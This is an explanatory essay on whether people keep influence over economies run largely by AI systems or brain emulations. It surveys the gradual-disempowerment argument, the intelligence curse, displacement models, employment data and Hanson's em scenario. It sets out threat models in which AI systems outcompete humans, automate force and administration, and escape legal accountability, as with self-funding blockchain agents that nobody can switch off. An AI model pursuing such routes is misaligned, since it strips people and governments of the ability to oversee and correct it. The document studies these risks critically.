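# Human influence over economies transformed by AI or digital minds

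## What it means to have influence over an economy

Influence over an economy is the capacity to affect what a society produces, who receives it and on what terms. Ordinary people have a fair amount of it today, though they mostly don't think of it as power. They take and leave jobs, choose what to buy, save, vote, and occasionally sue or protest. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers have begun to ask how much of this influence would survive if machines, whether AI systems or computer models of human brains, did most of the work. The question is partly personal (could people still make choices that matter?), partly political (would governments still listen to them?) and partly legal (would someone with a pension and a few shares, but whose labor nobody wanted, still get paid?).

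The word "influence" covers three different abilities: understanding economic changes, contesting them and steering them. When a tenant's rent goes up, for example, she understands the change if she can find out why, perhaps because her landlord now uses pricing software that tracks vacancies nearby. She contests it if she takes the increase to a tribunal that can cancel it. She helps steer rents if she and her neighbours elect a council that caps increases across the city.

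Having one of these abilities does not guarantee the others. A tenant can win at the tribunal because the landlord missed a deadline, without ever learning how the software works, and an economist who knows exactly how it works may still have to pay the rent it sets. Contesting also has less reach than steering, since it undoes one decision after it is made and leaves the pricing rule in place for everyone else. Understanding does come first to some extent, though, because a tenant who has no idea that software set her rent will have trouble saying what was wrong with it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), whose title refers to a step-by-step loss of human influence as machines replace human participation, describes an extreme case in which people lose the ability to understand the economy. In that case, financial markets move too fast for human participants, and the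 whole economy becomes too complex for people to make informed decisions in it or to regulate it.

### The channels people have now

People exercise these abilities through a handful of channels, and the channels differ in how far they depend on a person being economically useful.

| Channel | What people do with it | Does it depend on being economically useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Bargain, strike, quit, refuse certain employers | Yes, directly: an employer has to need the work |
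| Spending | Buy, switch brands, boycott | Indirectly: most people's money comes from wages |
| Ownership | Vote shares, sell them, run a business, decide how to use land | Not once a person owns the asset, though many people save for it out of wages |
| Votes | Elect and remove governments | Not in law |
| Courts | Sue, appeal, defend a claim | Not in law, though lawyers cost money |
| Protest | March, occupy, petition | Not formally, though a government that needs the protesters has more reason to give way |

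Work is the clearest case. A strike hurts an employer only if the strikers are hard to replace. The same is true of a less visible kind of pressure that Kulveit and colleagues mention, which is choosing to work in some industries and not others. An industry that many people think is harmful may have to pay more or accept worse staff. If it could hire competent AI workers, it could avoid both.

Influence through spending is less clear. Consumer spending accounts for around 70% of US gross domestic product, according to the figure Kulveit and colleagues cite, so consumers together have a lot of influence. This influence depends on having an income, which most people currently get from wages. But a retired teacher has an income without an employer, and she still helps decide what the supermarket stocks.

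The last three channels may be less safe than they look. By law, an unemployed person's vote counts as much as a surgeon's. But whether governments would keep heeding voters they did not need as taxpayers, soldiers or officials depends on politics, and people disagree about whether they would.

### Explicit and implicit influence

Explicit influence is deliberate action to steer an economy, such as voting, striking, boycotting, suing or protesting. Implicit influence is the influence people have, whether or not they mean to use it, because firms and states need their work, spending and taxes. For example, when a café owner cannot find staff and raises pay, everyone who could have taken the job and didn't has contributed a little to the raise, even though nobody went on strike or voted for it.

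Consumer choice can be either an explicit or an implicit influence on the economy, depending on what the buyer intends. Kulveit and colleagues list it among the explicit mechanisms, but they also write that most of what drives the economy is implicit preference, which shows up in consumer behaviour. Boycotting a coffee chain is explicit influence, while buying a coffee every morning is implicit influence that keeps the farmers, shippers and baristas at work.

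They suspect that implicit influence does more than explicit influence to keep economies and states serving human interests, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it. But this also means that nobody has directly observed what happens when it is lost, so the case for its importance has to rest on theory and partial comparisons.

### Agents, ems and the division of income

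An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as buying a train ticket or haggling over a phone contract. Someone who uses an agent gives up some choices, but not necessarily control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation alone does not disempower a society, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A traveller gives up very little if they can read the agent's receipts, cancel the ticket and switch to a rival agent, but a good deal if they can do none of these, even if the tickets are cheap.

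A whole-brain emulation would be a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. The economist Robin Hanson, who has worked out a scenario of an economy run by such emulations, calls them "ems". "Digital mind" is a wider term for any mind that runs on a computer, whether an em or an advanced AI, and it leaves open whether that mind is conscious. The difference between an agent and an em matters considerably for influence, because an agent acts for somebody else, while an em, if it behaved like the person it copied, would presumably want things for itself, such as pay, security and perhaps a vote.

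Economists divide national income into a labour share, which goes to people for their work, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of assets such as machines, buildings, land and patents. Take a bakery with $100,000 left after it has paid for flour and power. If $60,000 of that goes on wages, its labour share is 60%. That is also roughly the figure for the United States as a whole, and Kulveit and colleagues describe it as remarkably stable for over a century. (The economist Nicholas Kaldor put this stability among his "stylized facts" of growth in 1961; economists have argued since about whether it still holds.)

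Now suppose the owner installs machines that bake and sell the same bread unaided. The $60,000 goes to the bakery's owner and to whoever supplies the machines, while the former staff lose their wages and their ability to strike. National accounts would presumably record this as a rise in the capital share, because somebody owns the machines. Kulveit and colleagues would like statisticians to count an AI share separately from both labour and capital. That would still track only who receives income. To track who makes decisions, they suggest other measures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make and the amount of money that AI systems spend without supervision.

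### What makes a contract enforceable

People without wages would live on claims such as dividends, rents, pensions, insurance policies and payments from the state. Many of these are promises, and a written promise is an enforceable contract only if a court has authority over the party that made it, the court can impose a sanction, and someone is able to bring a claim. The sanction is usually an order to pay, backed by officers who can seize assets or freeze accounts if the debtor refuses. Bringing a claim requires standing, which is the legal right to bring it before a court, and enough money, time and evidence to use that right. Suppose an insurer stops paying a retired man's annuity. If he can sue and the insurer expects to lose, it will probably pay before any hearing. If no court will hear him, the insurer's assets are out of the court's reach, or he cannot afford to bring the case,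 he will have no income even though the terms of his policy have not changed.

### Having a say and living well

Influence and welfare often go together, but a person can have one without the other. The beneficiary of a large family trust may live in great comfort but have no say in what the trust owns, what it sells or how much she receives, because a trustee decides. A smallholder in a poor democracy may vote in every election, speak at the village meeting and win a boundary dispute in court, and still be unable to afford a doctor.

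Kulveit and colleagues make this distinction by separating relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep substantial wealth and purchasing power while their share of control over the economy shrinks. Output may grow quickly at the same time, which would help to hide the change. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a nominally rich economy, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or because human customers account for so little of the economy that firms stop maintaining supply chains for them. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as humanity's loss of meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and of any realistic means of regaining it. Their definition also allows for survival and material prosperity.

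Kulveit and colleagues argue that in the trust beneficiary's position, humanity would lose the ability to direct resources towards ends of its own choosing. They regard this as an enormous loss even if quality of life never falls. Not everyone will agree, but even someone who cares only about living standards has a practical reason to object, because the beneficiary's comfort lasts only as long as the trustee's goodwill or a court's willingness to enforce the deed. A cheque from the state to every citizen could end poverty and still leave its recipients in the same position.

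### Where things stand in late 2026

Full automation of human work and emulation of a human brain are both still hypothetical, and every national economy still runs on human labour. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that many scenarios in which humans lose control depend on capabilities that nobody has demonstrated, or on social conditions that may never arise. However, firms are adopting AI quickly, and there are some early signs of change in who gets hired.

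Estimates of how fast AI is spreading depend on who is asked and how. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks about whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's chart of the bureau's data, gives 24.6% of US businesses for 21 September to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025. The chart starts a separate line where the bureau reworded its question, so part of the rise may come from the wording. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the survey used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services" and has asked about AI in any business function since November 2025. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of businesses reported using AI and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months, so the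 autumn figure is slightly above what businesses had expected.

A count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, plotted the bureau's 22 October release by firm size and found that 40.7% of businesses with 250 or more employees used AI, averaged over six surveys, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The weighted figure is a better guide to influence because it shows how many people work at firms that use AI, though not how many of them use it themselves.

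Other estimates are much higher. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia at about the same time. In that survey, 69% of firms reported some current use of AI (78% in the United States), most commonly for text generation, with small effects so far on employment and productivity. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product as of September 2026. That figure appears to come from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers may not be representative of businesses in general. None of these figures distinguishes between firms that use AI to draft emails and firms that let AI agents choose their suppliers,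 although it is the second use that affects who makes decisions.

The most detailed employment evidence comes from the records of ADP, a US payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used them to follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and found no widespread job loss up to June 2026. Employment in the sample grew about 6% overall from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and about 4% in the fifth of occupations that are most exposed to AI, those whose tasks language models could most readily take on.

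Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. The headline finding follows from these figures: young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in data to July 2025. Declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than assist with them. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, which makes it harder to contest. A dismissed worker can challenge the decision, perhaps with a union's help, but a graduate whom nobody hired has no decision to challenge and no union to help, and may never learn whether AI was involved.

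Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. Some of the divergence predates ChatGPT, the pattern weakens when they control for education, and it is stronger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which extends the data monthly, reported on 21 October 2026 that the declines among early-career workers in exposed jobs were deepening, with fainter signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34. It also notes that with the fullest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and that factors other than AI probably explain the earlier declines.

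Evidence from other countries is similar and has similar gaps. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues find in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022, while total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. South Korea's central bank counted 285,000 fewer employed people aged 15 to 29 in June 2026 than four years earlier, with 94% of the fall in industries highly exposed to AI, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First*. Employment of people in their fifties rose in those industries. South Korea's young population is shrinking, which would lower youth employment with or without AI, but would not by itself explain why the losses were so concentrated in those industries.

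## The argument that people have a say because they are needed

Weaker hiring of young people is bad for those people whatever one thinks about power. It bears on everyone else's influence only if employers' need for workers is part of what gives ordinary people a say. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it is, and that votes, boycotts and other deliberate ways of steering would lose much of their force without it. Applied to the economy, their argument has six steps:

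1. The economy mostly produces what people want, though nothing guarantees that it will.
2. It does so partly because people steer it on purpose, and partly because it runs on their work and spending.
3. If machines took over the work, both kinds of influence would weaken, and production could drift away from what people want.
4. Markets already reward some things that harm people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
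5. Economic power buys political and cultural power, so a loss of influence over the economy spreads.
6. If these losses build up together, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently.

The claim that the economy runs on people rests on two figures from the last section: consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and the labour share is about 60%. Firms pay people to make things, and people spend that pay on things other people make. But consumer spending could continue even if wages disappeared. Some of it already comes from pensioners and people who live on dividends, and everyone else could also spend without wages if they owned machines or the state sent them money. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, but think it would take redistribution on an unprecedented scale.

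Earlier machines never took over all the work because they did narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left the rest to people. Someone with a calculator still had to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could do the rest as well. The whole argument depends on this claim, which nobody has shown to be true for all work. If some valuable tasks stayed with people, employers would still need people, and the argument would be weaker to that extent.

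Rising pay would not show that people will continue to be needed, either. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow while AI automates the first part of the work, then collapse before it automates the last. Workers could therefore get good raises for years and still be close to a steep fall in wages.

### Four pressures towards replacement

Even if AI could do the work, firms would have to choose to use it. Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons why they would.

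Competition pushes firms to automate decisions as well as labour. A firm whose managers approve every purchase will be slower than a rival whose software buys on its own, and if the software chooses as well as the managers do, the slower firm will lose customers. People therefore could not count on running firms that no longer employed them.

Another reason to prefer AI to human workers is scalability. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade and produces one surgeon, while anyone with enough computers can copy a trained AI system. Investors who want a business to grow quickly therefore have reason to prefer one that can grow by adding computers.

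Gaps in regulation also give employers a reason to choose machines over people. An American employer pays 7.65% of most wages in payroll taxes and has to meet rules on minimum pay and safety, but has no comparable obligations for software. China and the European Union already had binding rules on AI when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that it operated in a "regulatory vacuum", so the phrase was an exaggeration. But those rules were not designed to make software as expensive to use as staff, so software keeps this cost advantage.

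The last pressure is that people invest less in human skills when they expect AI to replace them. A student who thinks AI will soon translate everything doesn't learn Japanese, and a law firm that thinks AI will soon draft its contracts stops training juniors. Ten years later there are few translators or experienced lawyers to hire, so clients use AI even if it turned out worse than expected. The drop in junior hiring fits this account, but also several others.

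A legislature could narrow the regulatory gap by taxing AI and could pay for training that firms no longer provide. It would have more trouble with scalability, which is inherent to software.

Prices would partly determine whether the disempowerment was relative or absolute, because people could become unable to meet basic needs even if their incomes rose. Suppose a household earns $40,000 and pays $16,000 in rent. Its income rises to $60,000, but demand for land from data centres and solar farms pushes the rent up to $64,000. The household can no longer afford its home, even though films, tutoring and medical advice may be almost free.

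### From economic power to political power

Companies already turn money into political influence through lobbying, donations and media ownership. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades shaping policy and public attitudes. Politicians may also favour an industry without being lobbied, because their voters' prosperity depends on it. If AI firms earned most of a country's income, they could gain more political influence in these ways.

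The state would also need its citizens less. Governments have relied on citizens for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for officials, and this gives citizens leverage. A government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated, and one that orders its soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. Kulveit and colleagues expect this leverage to weaken as AI firms supply the revenue and AI systems do the policing and paperwork. They compare the result to rentier states, which depend on oil or other resource income and are examined in a later section.

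The obvious remedy for lost wages is to tax AI firms and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. The government now depends on its citizens' taxes, but under this arrangement citizens would depend on payments that the government could threaten to withhold. The objection is serious for a dictatorship. In a working democracy, the recipients also vote on the size of the payment, so how serious the objection is depends on whether their votes still count.

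### What the "intelligence curse" adds

A related argument starts from the incentives of powerful organisations. Drago and Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) adapts the economists' idea of a "resource curse", in which oil or mineral wealth can leave a country's people worse off. Their concern, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), is that if AI becomes the dominant factor of production, there will be less incentive to invest in people.

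A government that wants a strong economy today needs schools, clinics and a fair amount of freedom for scientists and entrepreneurs. It would provide many of these even if it cared nothing for its citizens. If its revenue came from data centres, another power station might bring in more than another university. Firms make a similar calculation when they decide whether to train staff.

This argument adds a claim about budgets to Kulveit and colleagues' account, which is largely about a drift that nobody has to intend. Someone decides each budget, so one can check whether states and firms that earn more from machines spend less on people. The argument also includes a loss that would not show up in statistics on wages and voting. At present, talent is surprisingly hard to buy. Able people are scarce and hard to identify, and they often have ambitions of their own, so an engineer with no savings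 can bargain with investors or set up a company that beats theirs. If investors could run a thousand copies of an excellent AI engineer, they would not need to bargain with her. She might live comfortably on a state income and still have lost the main way people without money gain power.

But incentives are only part of why states spend on people. Many governments pay for the care of people with severe disabilities who will never repay the cost in taxes. The argument gives a reason to expect less spending on people, but not to expect none.

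*The Intelligence Curse* proposes, among other remedies, democratising institutions and bringing them closer to ordinary people as AI becomes more powerful. If the argument is right, timing matters because unions and electorates can get better terms while employers and governments still need them.

### When displacement is gradual and when it is sudden

People's chance of responding in time depends on how fast they lose their place in the economy. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that steady improvement in AI could displace workers gradually or all at once. The three work at Google DeepMind and stress that the model is not a forecast.

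Every worker in the model, human or AI, has some skill at each task and a coordination score for how well it works with others. Better task skills raise output per worker in a firm of any size. Better coordination lets a firm grow larger before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims cancel out the gains from dividing up the work. In the paper's main example, the most productive size for a firm is

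best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1,

where c is the average coordination score of its workers. At a score of 0.75, the best size is 6 workers. At 0.95 it is 34, and once the score reaches 1 there is no limit, so one giant firm could supply a whole market.

People who are individually worse than an AI system can still outperform it as a team. In the example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Because a weak skill drags down the whole product, either of them working alone has an overall competence of only 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both tasks, so its competence is 5. A mixed firm of six makes 13.8 units per person, while a firm of six coders makes 5.0. An AI system that scored 4 on both tasks would outperform either specialist working alone, but not the mixed team.

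Imas and colleagues then improve the AI in two ways. They assume that nobody will work for a wage below 1, which is also the cost of running one copy of the AI.

| | Gradual displacement | Sudden displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Where people work | In firms that also use AI | In firms that employ only people |
| What improves | AI's task skills, from 3 to 3.4 | AI's coordination, from 0.80 to 1.04 |
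| What stays fixed | AI's coordination, at 0.96 | AI's task skills, at 4 |
| Specialists in work | Fall steadily from 4.58 to none, at a skill of about 3.3 | Stay at 12, then drop to none at a coordination of about 0.85 |

(The model allows fractions of a worker.) In the sudden case, the AI is still worse at the tasks than the human teams, but it wins because AI workers can work together productively in larger groups.

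The general rule turns on whether people and machines work better together or apart. Let a(h) be output per worker, at the best firm size, when a fraction h of the workers are human. If the curve of a(h) bulges upwards, a mixed workforce produces more than the two groups would separately. Firms then mix them, and shift the mix gradually as AI improves. If the curve sags, people and machines sort into separate firms. With one type of human worker, and AI-only firms already in the market, human-only firms then survive as long as

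a(1) / w > a(0) / r,

where w is the lowest wage people will accept and r is the cost of running one AI copy. The left side is what a dollar spent on people produces at that wage, and the right side is what a dollar spent on machines produces. Once the right side is larger, every human-only firm closes. The curve can also change shape as AI improves, so a slow rise in unemployment could come before a sudden one.

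The model doesn't include voters, unions or governments, so any conclusion about people's ability to respond is an inference. In the gradual case, when workers lose their jobs, their employer still needs some of their colleagues, who can strike or negotiate over what happens next. But it is hard to notice the change in time, because a firm that doesn't replace people who leave may never make an announcement that anyone could oppose. By the time the pattern is clear, there may be too few staff left to bargain.

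If the job losses were sudden, everybody would notice them, and thousands of people who lost their livelihoods in the same month for the same reason could form a political movement. But they could not use a strike to apply pressure, because their own employers would be closing and the AI-only firms would never have employed them. Without that economic leverage, they would have to rely on votes, protest and the courts.

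The warning signs would also differ. In the gradual example, the specialists' wage stays at the minimum throughout, and only the number of jobs falls. In the sudden example, everyone has a job until the end, so the falling wage is the only warning, and a government that watched only the unemployment rate would miss it. By the paper's formulas, that wage is about 13% above the minimum when AI's coordination score is 0.80 and falls to the minimum at about 0.85.

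Tests of AI might not help either. Imas and colleagues point out that an economy close to such a tipping point could reorganise after an improvement in coordination too small for any benchmark to detect, because most test one system alone. They want researchers to measure how output grows as more AI copies work together, and to track whether AI-only firms are taking over markets.

According to the cited evidence, AI systems are still poor at teamwork. Doubling the number of AI agents on a job raises output by only roughly 40% to 60%, though this ignores the value of finishing sooner. The closest case to sudden displacement so far may be freelance websites, where each worker is in effect a one-person firm. Jobs and earnings there fell after generative AI arrived.

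### Would people lose the vote?

People would not lose the vote just because they lost implicit influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections might continue but matter less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and citizens might no longer understand those laws well enough to object.

The argument that governments will stop listening to people once they no longer need them assumes that need is the main reason they listen. Elections give them another reason, because a government that loses has to leave office. In a country where nine voters in ten lived on payments from the state, any party that wanted to win would have to offer those voters something. Pensioners already get a great deal of attention from politicians, although few employers need them. A later section examines how far this example applies.

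People's usefulness matters more to whether a government that loses an election actually leaves. A president who refuses to go needs soldiers, police and tax collectors to keep obeying, and some of them may not. If machines that followed every order did those jobs, that check would disappear. The greatest danger to the vote therefore comes from automating force and administration. A country could automate all its factories and offices and still keep a human army and human election officials. Kulveit and colleagues may be right that similar incentives push towards automating these jobs too, but a legislature could refuse to allow it.

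A government could also keep counting votes honestly while voters had less and less influence over it. If a few firms earned most of the national income, they could pay for most campaigns and own most news outlets. This already happens to some extent, which makes it more plausible than a coup but also makes it harder to say when democracy has failed. So if people were no longer economically useful, their votes would be easier to take away or bypass, but other things would have to go wrong as well.

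### Where competition between states comes in

Most of the argument would hold even if the world had only one country. Firms would still compete for customers, AI companies would still lobby, and a world government could come to need its citizens less. Rivalry between states matters when voters notice what is happening and try to stop it.

If a country requires people to make all major business decisions and taxes AI firms to support human jobs, its economy will probably grow more slowly. Its voters could accept that indefinitely if the country had no rivals. But Kulveit and colleagues fear that when countries compete, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least influence. The pressure to hand decisions to AI would be greatest in defence, where a government may not dare to wait for human decisions if its enemies don't.

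How strong this pressure is depends on how far a country falls behind by protecting its people's influence. If two countries start with equal economies and protection cuts one's growth from 10% a year to 9%, the other's economy will be about 58% larger after fifty years. That would be uncomfortable, but many countries already live next to far larger neighbours. If protection cuts growth to 5%, the other's economy will be about ten times as large. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. A small lead in military AI might also matter more than these differences in size, while a treaty could reduce the disadvantage by holding every country to similar rules. Without competitive pressure, the argument shows only that governments could neglect their people, not that they would have to.

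### Would the public stand by?

Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat the public as onlookers. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and argues that every feedback loop they describe makes matters worse, while real societies also have loops that slow things down: job losses make people angry, angry people organise, and governments respond with limits or compensation.

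People also act on what they expect. Customers who believe that a sound bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička suggests that politics may similarly depend on whether the public blames AI for layoffs, even if the real cause was bad management. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sharp break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, possibly before such AI exists. He imagines a bloc of people whose living depends on the AI industry opposing a bloc of people it has displaced. He also expects the outcome to vary by country, and suggests that the European Union, for instance, may be better able to absorb job losses than the United States.

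This is a good objection to the idea that the whole world will move smoothly in one direction, but it does less to show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and he concedes that their direct effect was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to resist by trying to use the state to protect their position, and companies to use their growing wealth to oppose them. The two sides disagree mainly about who would win. In Jedlička's favour, many of the people whose jobs are now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were.

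In the workshop paper *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) worries about almost the opposite, that the public and its governments will react to the wrong things. "Policy myopia" means dealing with visible crises before slow problems, and "post-AGI" describes a world with artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that select news to attract attention push the most dramatic events to the top. Governments move money and staff to each emergency in turn, and the experts who worked on long-term risks leave. Citizens keep their votes throughout, but eventually nobody in government can question what the AI systems recommend, and those systems go on applying values that people held decades earlier.

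Sahoo simulated this process and found that it took 15 to 20 years for human institutions to lose the capacity to recover, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as formal ways of contesting AI decisions. These figures come from a model rather than government records, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show when institutions would reach that point. The mechanism is familiar, but Sahoo treats it as harder to escape than it has been so far. Many countries, for example, have already made their central banks independent so that long-term decisions don't follow the news. Sahoo's proposals are similar, and include protected budgets for prevention and a requirement that people deliberate over the most important decisions.

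A short-sighted government would miss a problem like gradual displacement inside mixed firms. It would give the collapse of human-only firms its full attention, but it would treat the collapse as an emergency, making relief payments to the people affected and perhaps giving little thought to who controlled the firms that replaced their employers.

### Could a willing government act?

Veitch (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that neither democracies nor the strictest authoritarian states can hold the emerging power of autonomous AI to account. This challenges the assumption, made throughout the discussion so far, that a government could control AI if it wanted to. If Veitch is right, keeping the vote would not be enough, because voters would be electing governments that could not carry out their wishes.

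His argument depends on distinguishing conduct that breaks the law from conduct that the law cannot classify. When an AI company copies novels to train its models, a court can decide whether that was legal. Veitch thinks the law cannot classify the later decisions of an autonomous AI agent in this way, because the agent is not a legal person, its makers did not choose its particular actions, and punishment means nothing to it. He calls such conduct "a-legal", meaning neither legal nor illegal. His hardest case is software that runs on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, and controls its own money there, so no single company or government can easily switch it off.

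Veitch is persuasive that enforcement is difficult, because big companies can move between jurisdictions faster than regulators can cooperate, and governments that buy surveillance tools have their own reasons for keeping them secret. His claim that the law has nothing to apply to AI agents is less persuasive. A dog is not a legal person, but a court can make its owner pay for a bite. Legislatures can similarly make whoever builds, runs or profits from an AI agent liable for what it does, without deciding whether the agent intended anything. That would fail if nobody within reach of a court owned or ran the agent, as with the blockchain software Veitch describes, but most AI systems run in data centres with identifiable owners.

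## Human influence in an economy run by brain emulations

Holding an owner responsible for a machine works only if the machine has an owner, and a brain emulation, or em, might refuse to be owned. Robin Hanson has been developing his scenario of an em economy since the 1990s. It is a difficult case for human influence because its workers have recognisably human minds but are cheap to copy and typically think about 1,000 times faster than people.

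### Why copying would lower wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) assumed that people would learn to copy brains before they understood them. ("Upload" is an older name for an em.) A programmer can move software to a new kind of computer without knowing how the software works, if she understands the language it is written in. Similarly, someone with a good model of each small part of a brain and a map of how the parts connect could build a working copy without knowing how the whole brain thinks.

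His main example is an em who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she expects the copy's life to be worth living on what it would earn. The copy could also borrow the money for its hardware and repay the loan out of its fees. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the fee, and copying stops only when the fee reaches the lowest that any capable em lawyer will accept. Suppose that is $10,000 a year, of which $5,000 goes on hardware. A human lawyer who needs $40,000 to live cannot compete. Most ems might refuse to copy themselves on these terms, but a few willing ones would be enough to push the fee down this far, and copies of one woman could end up making up a large fraction of all contract lawyers.

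*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy run by brain emulations, or "ems". Once about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs, and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of running an em. In his scenario, most ems live in a few hot, dense cities, because they think so fast that even a short signal delay disrupts conversation, and they spend most of their time working in virtual reality. Humans live elsewhere, earn no wages and resemble today's retirees, with growing wealth but a shrinking share of the total. The era lasts a year or two in calendar time.

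Interviewing Hanson in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Fitch notes that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. Hanson usually assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. This assumption is especially important here because it means his scenario describes what happens if politics mostly fails to intervene, so the scenario cannot be used as evidence that politics would fail to intervene.

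The scenario also needs cheap fast computers, detailed brain scans and good models of individual cells. As of 2026, published research is a long way from combining them for a human brain. White and colleagues mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986, and simulations still reproduce only part of what the worm does. In 2024, Dorkenwald and colleagues published the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Shiu and colleagues turned that map into a simulation the same year and correctly predicted which neurons make a fly start feeding when it tastes sugar, though their model neurons are highly simplified and do not learn. In mammals, the MICrONS Consortium mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing more than 200,000 cells in 2025. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and nobody has shown that a wiring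 map would be enough to reproduce one.

### How much happens while humans decide

For a brain emulation ("em") running at 1,000 times human speed, a calendar week feels like about 19 years, and a four-year presidential term feels like 4,000 years. Hanson also assumes that the em economy doubles every month, which makes it 4,096 times as large after a year.

| Human procedure | Calendar time | Time for a typical em | Growth of the economy meanwhile |
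|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a yes-or-no question | 1 minute | 17 hours | Almost none |
| Read a short brief and decide | 1 hour | 6 weeks | 0.1% |
| Obtain an emergency court order | 1 day | 2.7 years | 2.3% |
| Debate a bill | 1 week | 19 years | 17% |
| Hold a public consultation | 3 months | 250 years | 8-fold |
| Pass the next annual budget | 1 year | 1,000 years | 4,096-fold |

The em era in this scenario would be shorter than a presidential term.

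For taxes and budgets, the economy's growth rate matters more than how fast emulations think. If output doubled every month, a government that fixed its budget in January at a sum equal to 20% of output would be spending about 0.3% of output by July. Thinking speed matters more in a dispute, because emulations would have much more subjective time to prepare than humans.

This economy would seem to grow slowly to ems. An em running at the typical speed would experience a monthly doubling as taking 83 years, which is growth of less than 1% a year. Ems could run elections, courts and annual budgets much like today's, at their own pace. Even if the economy were stable by ems' standards, humans would have trouble governing it because they would be slow compared with ems.

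The growth figure is much more doubtful than the speed. Hanson bases it partly on how fast factories could reproduce themselves. A 3D printer that could make all its own parts, for example, might do so in one to five weeks. He also bases it on history, since growth sped up enormously when farming replaced foraging and again when industry replaced farming. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason University, writes in his Econlib review of the book that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning rules, scarce natural resources and crucial tasks that ems do badly and humans have to do at their usual pace.

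Caplan means this as a point about growth, but a bottleneck under human control also gives humans bargaining power. An em city that needs a human planning board's approval has to accommodate the board. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that earlier eras overcame similar obstacles and that a city or nation might remove them to gain a chance of dominating the world. If so, the planning board's power would last only as long as every rival city had a similar board or treaties stopped cities from competing in this way.

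### What people could still understand, contest and steer

Humans would first have trouble understanding what was happening in the em economy. Someone who read the news every morning would have 2.7 years of em life to catch up on. Hanson expects ems to record their lives and keep archived copies of themselves, so information would be plentiful, but no human could read it as fast as ems produced it. People would depend on summaries written by ems. Humans might still follow prices. Hanson suggests that em cities could use decision markets, in which speculators bet on what would happen if the city adopted a policy. A human could quickly see from the prices that speculators expected a new tax to reduce output, but couldn't tell from them why the speculators expected this.

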